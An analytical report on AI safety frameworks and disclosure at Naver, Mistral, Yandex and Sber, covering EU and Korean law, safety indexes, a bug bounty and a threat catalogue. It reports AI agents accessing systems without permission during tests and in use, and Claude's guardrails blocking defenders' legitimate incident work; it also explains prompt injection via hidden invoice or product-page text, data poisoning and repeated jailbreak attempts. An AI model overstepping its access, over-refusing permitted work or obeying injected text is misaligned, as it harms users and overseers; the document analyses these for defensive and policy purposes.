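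Naver also runs safety evaluations to check whether a service works as intended and whether it produces harmful or inaccurate output. It uses the results to decide whether the service meets its safety standards. The framework does not include those standards, so outsiders cannot tell how strict they are.

CHEC 2.0 (Consultation on Human-centered AI's Ethics and Safety Considerations) is meant to make sure that all this happens. Naver's original CHEC, from 2022, dealt with ethics, and the new version adds safety. The team that builds a service consults the company's AI Safety Center from planning until after launch, and problems found in use are added to the list of risks. According to Lee, Naver took its AI Tab, a conversational search service, through CHEC 2.0 from design to launch. *10 Million People Have Used Naver's AI Tab* (Lee, 2026) reports that the service had passed 10 million users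 by mid-July, so a mistake in that review would have reached a large part of the country.

Oversight has three layers. The teams that run the services carry out the framework, and the AI Safety Center and a risk management working group guide and support them. The board of directors makes the final decisions through its risk management committee. The board also had final authority in 2024, which is stronger oversight than G42 or Cohere offers.

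Naver founded the AI Safety Center in March 2026 under its Chief Corporate Responsibility Officer. Its counterpart in the 2024 framework, the Future AI Center, reported directly to the chief executive and had about 100 staff, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*. The Future AI Center was also responsible for advancing Naver's AI technology, which was an awkward fit with its safety role. A centre devoted to safety should find it easier to object to a product, but it may have less access to the chief executive, who can stop one.

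There is some evidence that Naver uses the new framework. In September 2026 the company published a progress report on how it had applied ASF 2.0 to actual services, according to 정 (2026), in *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개*. The headline of 이데일리's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026) gives the scale as 110 risks and 10,000 checks, an average of about 90 checks per risk. These figures measure effort. The number of checks that services failed, and the changes Naver made as a result, would be better evidence of safety. Still, Naver reported on the framework's use within ten weeks of publishing it, which is much better than never showing outsiders how it is applied.

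### What the new version leaves out

Naver explains that it based the new classification in ASF 2.0 on the misuse risks in its 2024 framework. ASF 2.0 does not mention loss of control, the other half of the old framework, and it drops the three-month evaluations and the sixfold rule. It also sets no capability threshold and does not mention weapons or cyberattacks.

Naver's new matrix also no longer has a "do not deploy" cell. The highest rating leads to an assessment before launch and more evaluations after it. Naver could still hold back a service that failed its safety evaluation.

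Naver may not have dropped the older promises altogether. The cover of the longer copy of the 2024 framework lists the AI Safety Center as the document's manager. The Center did not exist until March 2026, so Naver was still updating the document this year. But ASF 2.0 refers to the first framework as a "Beta" and does not indicate that the quarterly evaluations continue. If they have stopped, Naver no longer has the thresholds or the halting rule that it promised at Seoul. Its first framework had met that promise only in part.

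### A shopping agent under both frameworks

Naver's shopping agent is an example of this change. An agent is an AI system that takes actions for its user as well as answering questions. Naver released a beta version in its shopping app in February 2026, at first mainly for electronics, household and lifestyle goods, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Launches AI Agent That Helps With Personalized Shopping*. By July, the full version was helping customers from recommendation through to purchase, according to 서울신문's *네이버 ‘쇼핑 추천’ vs 다음 ‘검색 요약’… 국내 포털 AI 전면전* (2026).

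A customer might ask such an agent to find a heater for her mother's bedroom for under 80,000 won. Under the 2024 framework, reviewers would look mostly at the model behind the agent. If they had evaluated the model in the past three months and it had not grown sixfold since, the loss-of-control scale would require nothing more. In the misuse matrix, a shopping assistant has a general purpose and probably a low need for guardrails, so Naver would deploy and monitor it.

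Under ASF 2.0, the team would review the nine kinds of risk. Shopping is in the general domain, but an agent that covers many kinds of goods and helps people spend money would probably rate as a notable risk. The team would then have to put safety measures in place before launch. The table compares how the two frameworks handle five things that could go wrong.

| Problem | 2024 framework | ASF 2.0 |
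|---|---|---|
| The agent picks a heater that its maker recalled over fires | Misses it | Users' physical safety |
| A seller hides text on a product page that makes the agent order ten heaters | Arguably misuse | Users' economic value |
| The agent steers older customers towards dearer models | Misses it | Unjust discrimination against users |
| A user asks which products on sale would make a poison gas | Naver must restrict such special-use abilities | Physical safety of members of society, if the team thinks of it |
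| Naver swaps in a far more capable model | New evaluation if performance has grown sixfold | No fixed trigger |

The newer framework is clearly better on the first three rows, which are the problems customers will meet. The fourth row depends on whether the team selling heaters can imagine the problem. The last row is the most serious gap. If the new model were also very good at finding flaws in other people's software, the shopping service's domain and scope would stay the same, and its rating might not change either.

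### Naver's reasons

One of Naver's three reasons for the change is that AI is now built into its services, increasingly as agents, and that the same model carries different risks in different settings. This is true, and the heater example shows why it matters. But it is a reason to review services as well as models, and Naver gives no argument for dropping the model reviews. Agents also make loss of control more relevant. Naver writes that they "autonomously reason and act within the scope delegated by users". An agent that exceeded that scope and resisted correction would be a small case of the loss of control that the 2024 framework was meant to address.

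Naver's next reason is that a single service now often combines several models, some Naver's own and some from other companies. A small model might sort incoming questions and send the hard ones to a larger model. Even if each model passes its own tests, the service could still fail because the small model misreads slang and lets a dangerous question through, and only a test of the whole service would find that failure.

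But Naver also makes models, and only Naver can test HyperCLOVA X before its release. A framework built around services also does little to reduce the risks from the smaller versions whose weights Naver has published, because people can run them outside Naver's services.

Naver, like Cohere, could have argued instead that its models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, but ASF 2.0 doesn't do so. Such an argument would fit the company's strategy. *If You Don't Know, Just Ask* (Lee, 2026) reports that Naver is concentrating on its own services rather than competing with the global giants on the performance of general-purpose models. ASF 2.0 also lacks the sixfold rule, which at least called for reassessment when a model had improved a great deal.

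### The AI Basic Act

The third reason is South Korea's AI Basic Act, which came into force on 22 January 2026 and imposes three sets of duties. Providers of generative AI must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI and, in many cases, label its output. The other two sets of duties apply to high-impact AI and to very large models, and they follow the same division between services and models as Naver's two frameworks.

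High-impact AI is AI used in sensitive areas such as healthcare, hiring and lending. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists operators' duties, including a user protection plan, a mechanism for human intervention and a record of safety measures. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* adds risk management plans and measures to make the system's results explainable. Operators must also try to assess how such AI would affect people's fundamental rights before they build it into a product. For instance, a hospital that used AI to decide which patients to see first would need a person able to overrule it.

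The duties for very large models start at 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual calculations) in training. The International Trade Administration also mentions two other criteria, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. Developers of such models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that one system can fall under both sets of duties.

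The Act explains much of what Naver added. Naver took its "special domain" from the legal definition of high-impact AI, and its section on telling users about generative AI closely follows the Act's transparency duties. A health agent, which Naver planned to unveil by the end of 2026, could well fall into the special domain. But the Act cannot explain why Naver left out model risk, because it has separate duties for that. At most, Naver could say that its models fall below the threshold at which those duties apply.

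There has also been little enforcement so far. The government has set a grace period of at least a year, during which it will generally hold no investigations and impose no fines. The International Trade Administration notes an exception for serious harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations, and Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that officials may extend the period. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes science ministry documents as intending an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Naver wrote its framework six months into this period, so, to its credit, it was preparing for future duties more than avoiding present penalties.

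### Two models that know how to hack

A project Naver announced in September 2026 is a hard test for a framework built around services. *Naver AI Is Defensive, LG Corp. AI Is Offensive* (Han, 2026) reports that Naver and LG are developing two cybersecurity models, each with 700 billion parameters, in a project led by the science ministry. Naver is training a version of HyperCLOVA X from scratch to defend computer systems, while LG is training its existing EXAONE model further on simulations of real attacks. LG's model attacks, Naver's defends, and the system then verifies the result. The partners plan to try the technology out in power, finance, telecommunications and defence, and to publish it in July 2027 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. Han does not say whether the release includes the offensive model.

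ASF 2.0 would handle part of this well. A tool that protects a power grid has a high impact, and Naver would have to consider what happens to households if the tool fails. But ASF 2.0 would not cover what people do with the published weights outside Naver's services. The 2024 matrix fits better. Under the 2024 matrix, a model with serious hacking skills has a special purpose, so Naver could not have released it openly. It would have had to restrict the model to authorised users or, if the model needed strong guardrails, withhold it.

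There is a real case for publishing the models, because small security firms cannot build them and attackers already have other tools. Naver and LG could support that case by testing how much the finished models would help an attacker and publishing the results. They plan to measure the models' offensive skill on a benchmark called CyberGym, but they count a high score as success. ASF 2.0 does not set a score that would be a reason not to publish.

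The Basic Act may not fill the gap. Naver is using 4,000 graphics processors for its model, and the partners have ten months. If every processor performed 400 trillion useful operations per second throughout, the total would be about 4 × 10²⁵, less than half the legal threshold. This is a rough estimate, and the newest chips could bring the total close to the threshold. Even so, a model built for cybersecurity could escape the duties for very large models because those duties depend on the amount of computation rather than on what the model can do.

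### Kakao, LG, SK Telecom and Upstage

Kakao, which runs South Korea's main messaging app, is moving in the same direction as Naver. Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads AI safety at the company, told its developer conference in October 2026 that Kakao was building a system to detect, assess and respond to the risks of AI agents. He said technical measures to detect those risks would reach its services soon. The plan's value will depend on what Kakao publishes once the measures are running.

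Kakao has also published safety results for particular models. In August 2026, according to Edaily, it reported results for two small open models from its Kanana-2 family, with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters, on AssurAI, a Korean-language test of harmfulness and bias. Kakao helped develop the test with a university and an industry association. Checking for harmful language and bias makes sense for models of this size, which are unlikely to give anyone expert help with a weapon, but the test would not be enough for a much larger model.

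LG AI Research's ethics principles and yearly accountability report cover the company's overall conduct, so they are of little help in judging whether a particular model, such as K-EXAONE 2.5, is safe to release. The company is now training a model to attack computer systems, and a published rule on who may use such a model would be more useful than another statement of principles.

SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, has governance principles called T.H.E. AI. Upstage is a start-up whose Solar model writes the search summaries on Daum, a rival of Naver. METR's list at the end of 2025 included no safety framework from SK Telecom, Upstage or Kakao. Among the Korean developers, then, only Naver has published a general framework that ever covered loss of control, and its newer version no longer does.

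## What Mistral must show the EU and what it shows the public

Naver's frameworks are public, so anyone can see which promises it dropped between 2024 and 2026. European law may require Mistral to give a regulator a safety framework and a detailed report on Large 4, but Mistral is harder to judge because the public could see little or nothing of either.

Disclosure to a regulator and disclosure to the public serve different purposes, and a developer can be good at one and poor at the other. Officials can read exactly how a tester got a model to write working malware and order the company to fix it, whereas publishing those details would teach everyone the method. But a regulator may be short of staff, or reluctant to embarrass its region's best-known AI company. Public documents let customers, researchers and competitors look for mistakes that officials missed.

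### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. These duties depend on the number of floating-point operations used to train the model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of models trained with more than 10²³ operations must meet transparency obligations and comply with EU copyright law. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models, and the developer must also ensure that the model is safe and secure. The 10²⁵ threshold is a tenth of South Korea's.

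The Act requires developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but as CSET points out, it is unclear what that means in practice. The Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025, supplies the detail. It is voluntary, and a developer that doesn't sign can try to comply with the Act in another way. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for every developer of general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security is relevant only to what the European Commission calls "the small number of providers of the most advanced models".

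Under the Act and the Code, different readers get different documents. The AI Office in the table is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

| What the developer provides | For which models | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All, except some open-source models | The AI Office, on request |
| Information for businesses that build on the model | All, except some open-source models | Those businesses |
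| Summary of the training data | All | Everyone |
| Safety framework | Those with systemic risk | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Model report | Those with systemic risk | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Reports of serious incidents | Those with systemic risk | The AI Office and, in some cases, national authorities |

The open-source exception probably does not help Mistral. Maier reports that any company offering Large 4 as a service needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral, and the Commission's guidelines do not treat a model with that kind of restriction as open source. The exception also does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

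According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Mistral has signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Mistral's signature on the safety chapter has practical consequences only if at least one of its models poses systemic risk.

### Does Large 4 pose systemic risk?

Neither Mistral nor the Commission seems to have announced whether Large 4 counts. Mistral does not appear to have published the model's training compute, though it has disclosed enough about its hardware for a rough estimate.

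Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the training took roughly two months. That is about 2 × 10¹⁰ processor-seconds, so to reach 10²⁵ operations, each processor would have had to average about 510 trillion useful operations per second, around a fifth of the chip's theoretical maximum in 16-bit arithmetic. Large training runs often achieve 30% or more of the maximum, which would put Large 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations or above. But at the 400 trillion per second assumed earlier for Naver's processors, the total would be about 8 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold.

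Another way to estimate the figure is to multiply six operations by the number of active parameters and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Large 4 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. It would have crossed the threshold if Mistral had trained it on about 34 trillion tokens. Alibaba reported using more than that, 36 trillion, for its Qwen 3 models in 2025.

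Large 4 is therefore more likely than not to be above the threshold, especially since Mistral kept training it for three more weeks after the preview. But if either estimate is off by a factor of two, that conclusion would change. A company that crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and it can argue that its model is not dangerous enough to count. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities, and Large 4's strength in cybersecurity would be an obvious reason to consider this.

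The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. An entry for Large 4 would settle the matter.

### The framework and the model report

If Large 4 does count, Mistral has substantial obligations to the AI Office. The Code's signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, which the Code defines as something that "goes beyond best practice" (quoted in METR, 2025). Campos lists four risks that every such framework must cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

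None of the frameworks that G42, Cohere and Naver have published covers all four.

The framework must also name who is responsible for what. The Commission's technology department, DG CNECT, analyses this part of the Code in *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published the day before Mistral released Large 4's weights. A company has to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. At Mistral, for example, a board committee might oversee the whole process, the head of research might own the risks of a new model, a risk officer might help manage and monitor them, and an auditor might check that the process works. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters for a smaller developer because the risk officer needs processor time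 to run the tests.

The model report covers a single model. Campos compares it to the detailed model cards, or system cards, of the leading American developers, except that the company gives it to the AI Office before or at release. In it, the company must explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable and what its tests found.

Outsiders may never see these documents. The Code asks signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Signatories may remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They also needn't publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process. Mistral could therefore follow the Code and have a detailed framework without showing the public any of it. This is less than Mistral promised at Seoul, where it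 committed to publishing its framework.

### What the Commission can do

Until August 2026 the Commission could not enforce these duties against developers of general-purpose models. It spent the first year helping the Code's signatories comply. Since 2 August it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, or order the developer to withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach €15 million, or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

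Mistral launched the preview of Large 4 two months after these powers took effect, so it could not count on the first year's leniency. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but this extension does not cover Large 4.

A regulator's power to recall a model is much weaker when the weights are open, because copies that people have already downloaded would keep working. The regulator can fully prevent harm from such a model only before the weights go online, when it has had the least time to read the report.

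Even if the Commission investigated, the public might not learn much, because the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. A regulator's silence about a company could mean that the regulator found no problem, has not looked, or is still arguing with the company in private.

### What Mistral published about Large 4

Mistral's most useful safety disclosure describes how it released the model. During the October preview, Mistral gave cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities" to red-team. This is a good way to test a model that will have open weights, since users will be able to remove its refusals.

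The arrangement had two weaknesses. Before testing began, Mistral promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. It could have broken that promise if the testers found something alarming, but the promise gave it a reason not to. Mistral also kept training the model during the testing, which considerably improved the model's programming and cybersecurity skills. Unless the testers repeated their work on the final version, some of their findings were about a weaker model than the one Mistral released.

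When Mistral released the weights, it reported that Large 4 refused an average of 96.6% of malicious requests in the cyber-related parts of three public safety tests, up from 95% for the preview. Mistral's chart puts Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 94%, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at 87%, Google's Gemma 4 at 84% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 51%. The comparison with DeepSeek may favor Mistral because it uses an older model than Mistral's charts of coding and cyber ability, which use DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

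A refusal rate of 96.6% is less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker can ask again. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of getting an answer, 20 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one wording will often refuse a similar one, but a patient attacker will also learn which wordings work best. The figure covers only cyber requests, so it doesn't show how Large 4 would answer a question about growing a pathogen. As Maier notes, none of these figures measures what happens after someone has trained the refusals away.

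Maier also reports that Mistral observed some cyber misuse in live traffic and is adjusting its guardrails. Companies don't often volunteer this information, and it is better evidence of monitoring than a statement that monitoring exists. It would be even more useful if it included how many cases there were and what the users were trying to do. The adjusted guardrails will not reach copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

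Developers usually report safety results in a model card. Mistral's documentation page for the preview gives the model's size, price and features, but no safety results. Mistral also released a model card with the weights, and according to Maier, it admits there that the leading Chinese open models are ahead.

Publishing the weights does not fill the gap. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) said that the weights reveal little about the model's strengths and faults, and reported that the security company Orange Cyberdefense planned to test it in depth. Open weights let outsiders run such tests without Mistral's permission, which no closed developer offers, but someone has to pay for the testing.

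### Last of nine companies

Mistral received the lowest score in the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the best-known public comparison of AI companies' safety practices. A panel of seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using a scale from 0 to 4.3 where 4 is an A. The institute, an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected the evidence up to 3 June 2026, so Large 4 is not included.

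| Company | Score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | No |
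| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No |

Mistral failed every area except information sharing. One of the areas it failed was risk assessment, which reviewers were meant to judge by the tests a company had carried out rather than by its promises. The Future of Life Institute cited no progress by Mistral and recommended that it publish a full safety framework and governance structure, take the most extreme risks seriously instead of downplaying them, and improve its "weak safety benchmark performance".

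The exact ranking means little, because Mistral would have tied with DeepSeek if one of the seven reviewers had graded it a full letter higher. The gap between Mistral and the leaders is too large for one reviewer's grade to explain.

Some of Mistral's low score reflects missing information. The institute's survey asked about things that companies rarely publish, such as internal whistleblower policies and outside testing, and Mistral gave up its chance to supply that evidence by not responding. This also lowered its score directly, because taking part in the survey is one of the indicators. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute organised. A company could reasonably decline to sign it and still test its models well.

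The reviewers' treatment of regulation is also hard to follow. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D- for safety frameworks, though neither has published one, and the Future of Life Institute says their ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment. Mistral got an F, although it had signed a Code that may oblige it to write a framework for the regulator. The reviewers may have thought the European duties too new to count, since the Commission could not yet enforce them in June. But the grades could mislead readers into thinking that Z.ai's own framework was better than Mistral's, when the institute found that neither company had published one.

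The finding about safety benchmarks is the most damaging to Mistral because the benchmarks measure how models respond to requests for harmful or biased answers, and a model can do well on them whether or not its developer publishes a policy. Large 4 may well have improved on its predecessors, as its refusal rate suggests, but Mistral measured that rate itself.

It is unclear whether Mistral has published a framework since June. If Large 4 poses systemic risk, the company should by now have given one to the AI Office, and publishing a version with the secrets removed would take little extra work.

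### What went into the models

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives developers one point for each of 100 items of information they disclose about how they build their models and what happens to the models afterwards. Mistral scored 18 in the December 2025 edition, when the average was about 41.

Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* explains each of the company's scores, which are based on the model Mistral Medium 3. Mistral got zero on all 20 questions about training data, including where the data came from, how much there was, which languages it contained and whether any outsider had access to it. It also got zero for disclosing how much compute it used, how long the training run lasted, the type and number of processors, who supplied them, and how much energy they used. A developer could have earned the compute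 point by giving one number, accurate to one significant figure.

The gaps in the data section are deliberate. Stanford CRFM quotes Mistral's help page: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." Mistral says there that it keeps the datasets and training methods proprietary. Competitors could use this information, so Mistral has an obvious commercial reason to withhold it.

Mistral has since become more open about hardware. Its disclosures about Large 4's processors and data centres would probably earn it the points for hardware and supplier. But NVIDIA's page *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*, which describes a model Mistral released in March 2026, still lists the collection of training data as "Undisclosed". Mistral may have given more detail elsewhere, and the AI Act requires a public summary of the training data for models this recent.

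This secrecy fits poorly with Mistral's sales pitch. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, told Nolan that someone could alter a Chinese model's behaviour so that it leaked secrets from a company's systems. That is possible, but customers can't rule it out for Large 4 either, because Mistral won't show what it trained the model on. Mistral promises "clear lineage from inception to release", meaning that it trained the model itself in Europe. That is useful to know, but customers still have to trust Mistral about the rest.

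AI21 Labs scored 66 in the same Stanford index, more than three times Mistral's score, but like Mistral it had no safety framework on METR's list. It disclosed a great deal about how it made its Jamba models and much less about what it would do if one turned out to be dangerous.

The Swiss project Apertus discloses much more than Mistral. In September 2025 the technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released two Apertus models, the larger with 70 billion parameters, together with the code, the training methods and the means to reconstruct the training data. A researcher can check whether the data contained a particular virology paper, or train a small model without such papers to see what changes, which nobody outside Mistral can do with Large 4.

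Apertus is an easier case, because public institutions built it and don't need to protect a product from competitors. They trained the larger model on 15 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the project doesn't have to give the AI Office a framework or model report. Its openness about data lets outsiders investigate why a model has dangerous abilities, while Mistral's customers can only guess. This openness doesn't replace testing for those abilities, because a model can combine harmless facts into a harmful plan.

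### Mensch's case against his rivals

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told CNBC in September 2026 that the American debate over AI safety had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin, 2026, *A cover for the negligence*). He argued that companies need systems to contain AI agents, because an agent given many tools can do things that nobody expected. He added that Mistral gives its business customers systems for monitoring their agents. CNBC reported that the company has no plans to slow down.

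Recent events supported him. Constantin recalls that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website without permission earlier that month. In July, Anthropic had described three cases in which its Claude models reached the internet during a test and entered an organisation's real systems. A company that warns about losing control of future AI while failing to contain its present models deserves the criticism. Preventing such incidents also requires ordinary engineering, such as limiting which systems an agent can reach, which a company can do without settling any argument about superintelligence.

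Mistral has a related argument about refusals. Nolan reports that when OpenAI's models breached the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff tried to use Claude to respond. Claude's guardrails blocked much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from Z.ai. The safeguards hindered the defenders in this case, and safety indexes that reward refusals can easily miss this drawback.

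But Mensch's accusation doesn't show that Mistral is more careful. The public knows about the three Claude cases partly because Anthropic described them. Mistral discloses little, so outsiders might not know if its models had done the same thing in a test, and a low number of known incidents is weak evidence of safety. Its models have also been less capable than the leading American ones, so they have had fewer ways to cause trouble.

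The American debate has also had practical effects. The day before Mensch spoke, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model did not meet its safety standards. It would be odd to call that a cover for negligence, since at most it shows that OpenAI had built a model it could not safely sell and admitted it.

Mensch's remedy works best for Mistral's paying customers, who can use its monitoring systems, but it does nothing about a criminal who runs Large 4 on rented machines. Mensch also told CNBC that the American lead is "not extremely large" and that he expects Mistral's next generation to narrow it "very significantly". If he is right, Mistral will soon need the kind of plans for severe risk that its leadership has tended to dismiss.

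### From no public framework to no adequate practice

It is tempting to conclude from Mistral's missing framework that its safety practices are inadequate. The argument needs three premises:

1. Mistral has no public safety framework.
2. A company that had a framework would publish it.
3. A company without a framework cannot have adequate safety practices.

The evidence that Mistral has published no safety framework is good up to June 2026. METR's list and the Future of Life Institute's recommendation both support this, and Stelling and colleagues also found no framework. Mistral could have published one since then without attracting much notice, because a company can add a policy to its website without announcing it.

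The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a company would publish any framework it had. Under the Code of Practice, the full document goes to the AI Office, and Mistral may have legitimate reasons to keep parts of it private. It may also be secretive by habit, as it is about its training data. But Mistral promised at Seoul to publish a framework, and much richer companies with more secrets have done so. If Mistral has a good one, keeping it private hurts the company's credibility and gains it very little.

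The remaining premise is too strong for developers in general. Two engineers who test a small model carefully and decide not to release it have behaved well, even if they never wrote a policy. The premise is more convincing for Large 4, because Mistral cannot take back a mistake and the model is unusually good at finding and reproducing flaws in software. Besides testing such a model, the company has to know beforehand which result would stop the release. Mistral might have agreed on such a rule internally, but it could easily change a rule that nobody outside the company can see.

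So a missing public framework is evidence of inadequate practices, but it isn't proof. If half of all developers have adequate practices, and 80% of those publish a framework compared with 40% of the others, then one in four of the developers that publish nothing would still have adequate practices. These numbers are invented, and the one-in-four figure would be higher if careful companies often keep their frameworks private. The poor results on safety benchmarks would lower it, and the fact that the testing was done with reduced moderation would raise it.

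The Commission could remove much of this uncertainty by announcing whether it counts Large 4 as a model with systemic risk and whether Mistral has submitted a framework and a model report. Neither disclosure would reveal a trade secret or help an attacker.

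## Protecting AI systems from attack at Yandex and Sber

The main public safety documents from the two Russian developers deal mostly with attacks on AI systems, whereas Mistral's testers examined how an attacker could use Large 4. Yandex pays outsiders who report security flaws in its AI services, and Sber publishes a catalogue of threats to AI systems. This work protects users from theft and sabotage, but it covers only some of the ways a model can cause harm.

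### A hijacked agent and a willing adviser

A prompt injection is text that someone plants so that a model will treat it as an instruction. Suppose a firm lets an AI agent read and pay its invoices. A fraudster sends an invoice with an instruction, written in white on a white background, to send this month's payments to a new account. The staff don't notice the text, but the agent reads it and follows the instruction.

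In this case, AI security and preventing harm by the model are the same task, because an outsider has taken control of the system and it has hurt the people it works for. Having a person approve every new payee, for example, helps with both problems.

Suppose a customer logs in to a chatbot with his own password and asks how to grow and spread a dangerous bacterium, and the model gives an accurate, detailed answer. Security specialists traditionally ask whether an attacker has damaged the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and this exchange damages none of them. The logs contain only an ordinary request and its answer. To prevent this, the developer has to know that the model can give such advice, train it to refuse, and watch for people who get around the refusal.

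Guarding a model's weights can both protect the system from attack and keep it from people who would misuse it, which is why G42 ties protection against theft to dangerous capabilities. But guarding weights prevents misuse only when the model is closed, because anyone can download published weights. A criminal can then secure their own copy against attack and still use it to cause harm.

### What Yandex pays for

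A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find security flaws and report them privately. Yandex's *AI / ML Security*, a page dated September 2025, describes the company's bug bounty for its generative models. The bounty covers all Yandex services that use such models, including the Alice assistant, the Neuro search feature and the Shedevrum app. It also covers services that use a model in the background, for instance to rank search results.

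The size of the reward depends on how serious the flaw is, how easily someone could exploit it and whether it exposes sensitive data.

| Type of flaw | Example from Yandex | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on data or training | Planting bad data that changes a model's later answers | $2,000 to $11,000 |
| Leaks of sensitive data | Using a prompt to retrieve someone else's conversations | $1,500 to $11,000 |
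| Leaks of technical data | Extracting weights or technical details from system prompts | Up to $2,000 |
| Attacks on business decisions | Hiding instructions in a product description to raise its search ranking | $500 to $3,300 |
| Attacks on infrastructure | Making one user's prompt change the answers that others get | Up to $5,500 |
| Other flaws | Using a shopping plugin to buy goods for nothing | Up to $2,500 |

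The product description is a prompt injection like the one in the invoice, and much like the seller's trick against Naver's shopping agent. Yandex will pay for reports of it because it affects other people. It won't pay for injections that change only what the attacker sees, such as the style in which Alice talks to him.

Yandex offers a surprisingly low reward for extracting model weights. It seems to count weights as technical data, so a researcher who showed how to steal a whole model could get less than a fifth of the top reward for a leak of conversations. (The page prints both a dollar sign and a rouble sign beside the $2,000 figure, which would be a token payment in roubles.) These priorities make sense for a company that worries mainly about its customers' privacy, but a company that thought its model might be dangerous in the wrong hands would probably reverse them.

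Yandex also excludes what it calls ethical issues, so researchers earn nothing for showing that a model is biased, gets facts wrong or produces unethical content. They can report these problems by clicking the thumbs-down icon or writing to customer support. A researcher who got a free product out of the shopping plugin could earn up to $2,500, but one who tricked Alice into explaining how to make a nerve agent would probably earn nothing, because the answer is unethical content and only the attacker sees it.

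Part of this exclusion is reasonable. A chatbot can be rude or wrong in endless ways, and a company that paid for each example would be overwhelmed by reports that its engineers could not fix one by one. That reason doesn't apply to a reliable method of getting weapons advice, which is rare, serious and worth fixing. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered separate rewards for methods that get round their models' safeguards on biological weapons. Yandex could do the same without paying for every report of offensive output.

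Yandex may well test for dangerous answers outside its bug bounty, and it says on the same page that it takes the ethics of its models' answers seriously. The bounty is better evidence than that statement because Yandex offers to pay outsiders who find specific failures. The number of flaws researchers have reported, and how quickly Yandex fixed them, would be even better evidence.

### Sber's catalogue of threats

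In July 2026 Sber published an updated threat model for AI, a structured list of what could go wrong with a system and how. It describes 37 threats and 51 ways of carrying them out, according to CNews' *Сбербанк открыл доступ к собственной обновленной модели угроз* (2026). For each threat, Sber lists the possible consequences, the property of information it compromises, the parts of the system involved and the stages of the life cycle at which it arises.

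An invented example shows why the last of these is useful. A bank's assistant wrongly tells staff that they may refund any fee on request. An attacker could have caused this by planting false examples in the training data months before the assistant went into service, or by slipping a false page into the documents it consults every day. Both attacks damage the integrity of information and cost the bank the same amount. But the people who collect the data have to prevent the first before training starts, while whoever controls access to the documents has to prevent the second once the assistant is running.

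Sber updated its list because of multi-agent systems, retrieval systems and adapters. A retrieval system looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question, so anyone who can edit the documents can influence the answer. The usual defence is to control who may edit the documents and record where each one came from.

When several agents work together, a hijacking can spread from one to another. An agent that reads incoming email might pick up a hidden instruction and pass it to an agent that can make payments. The second agent, which hasn't read the email, would treat the instruction as a routine request from another agent. Developers can limit the damage by giving each agent only the access it needs and requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions.

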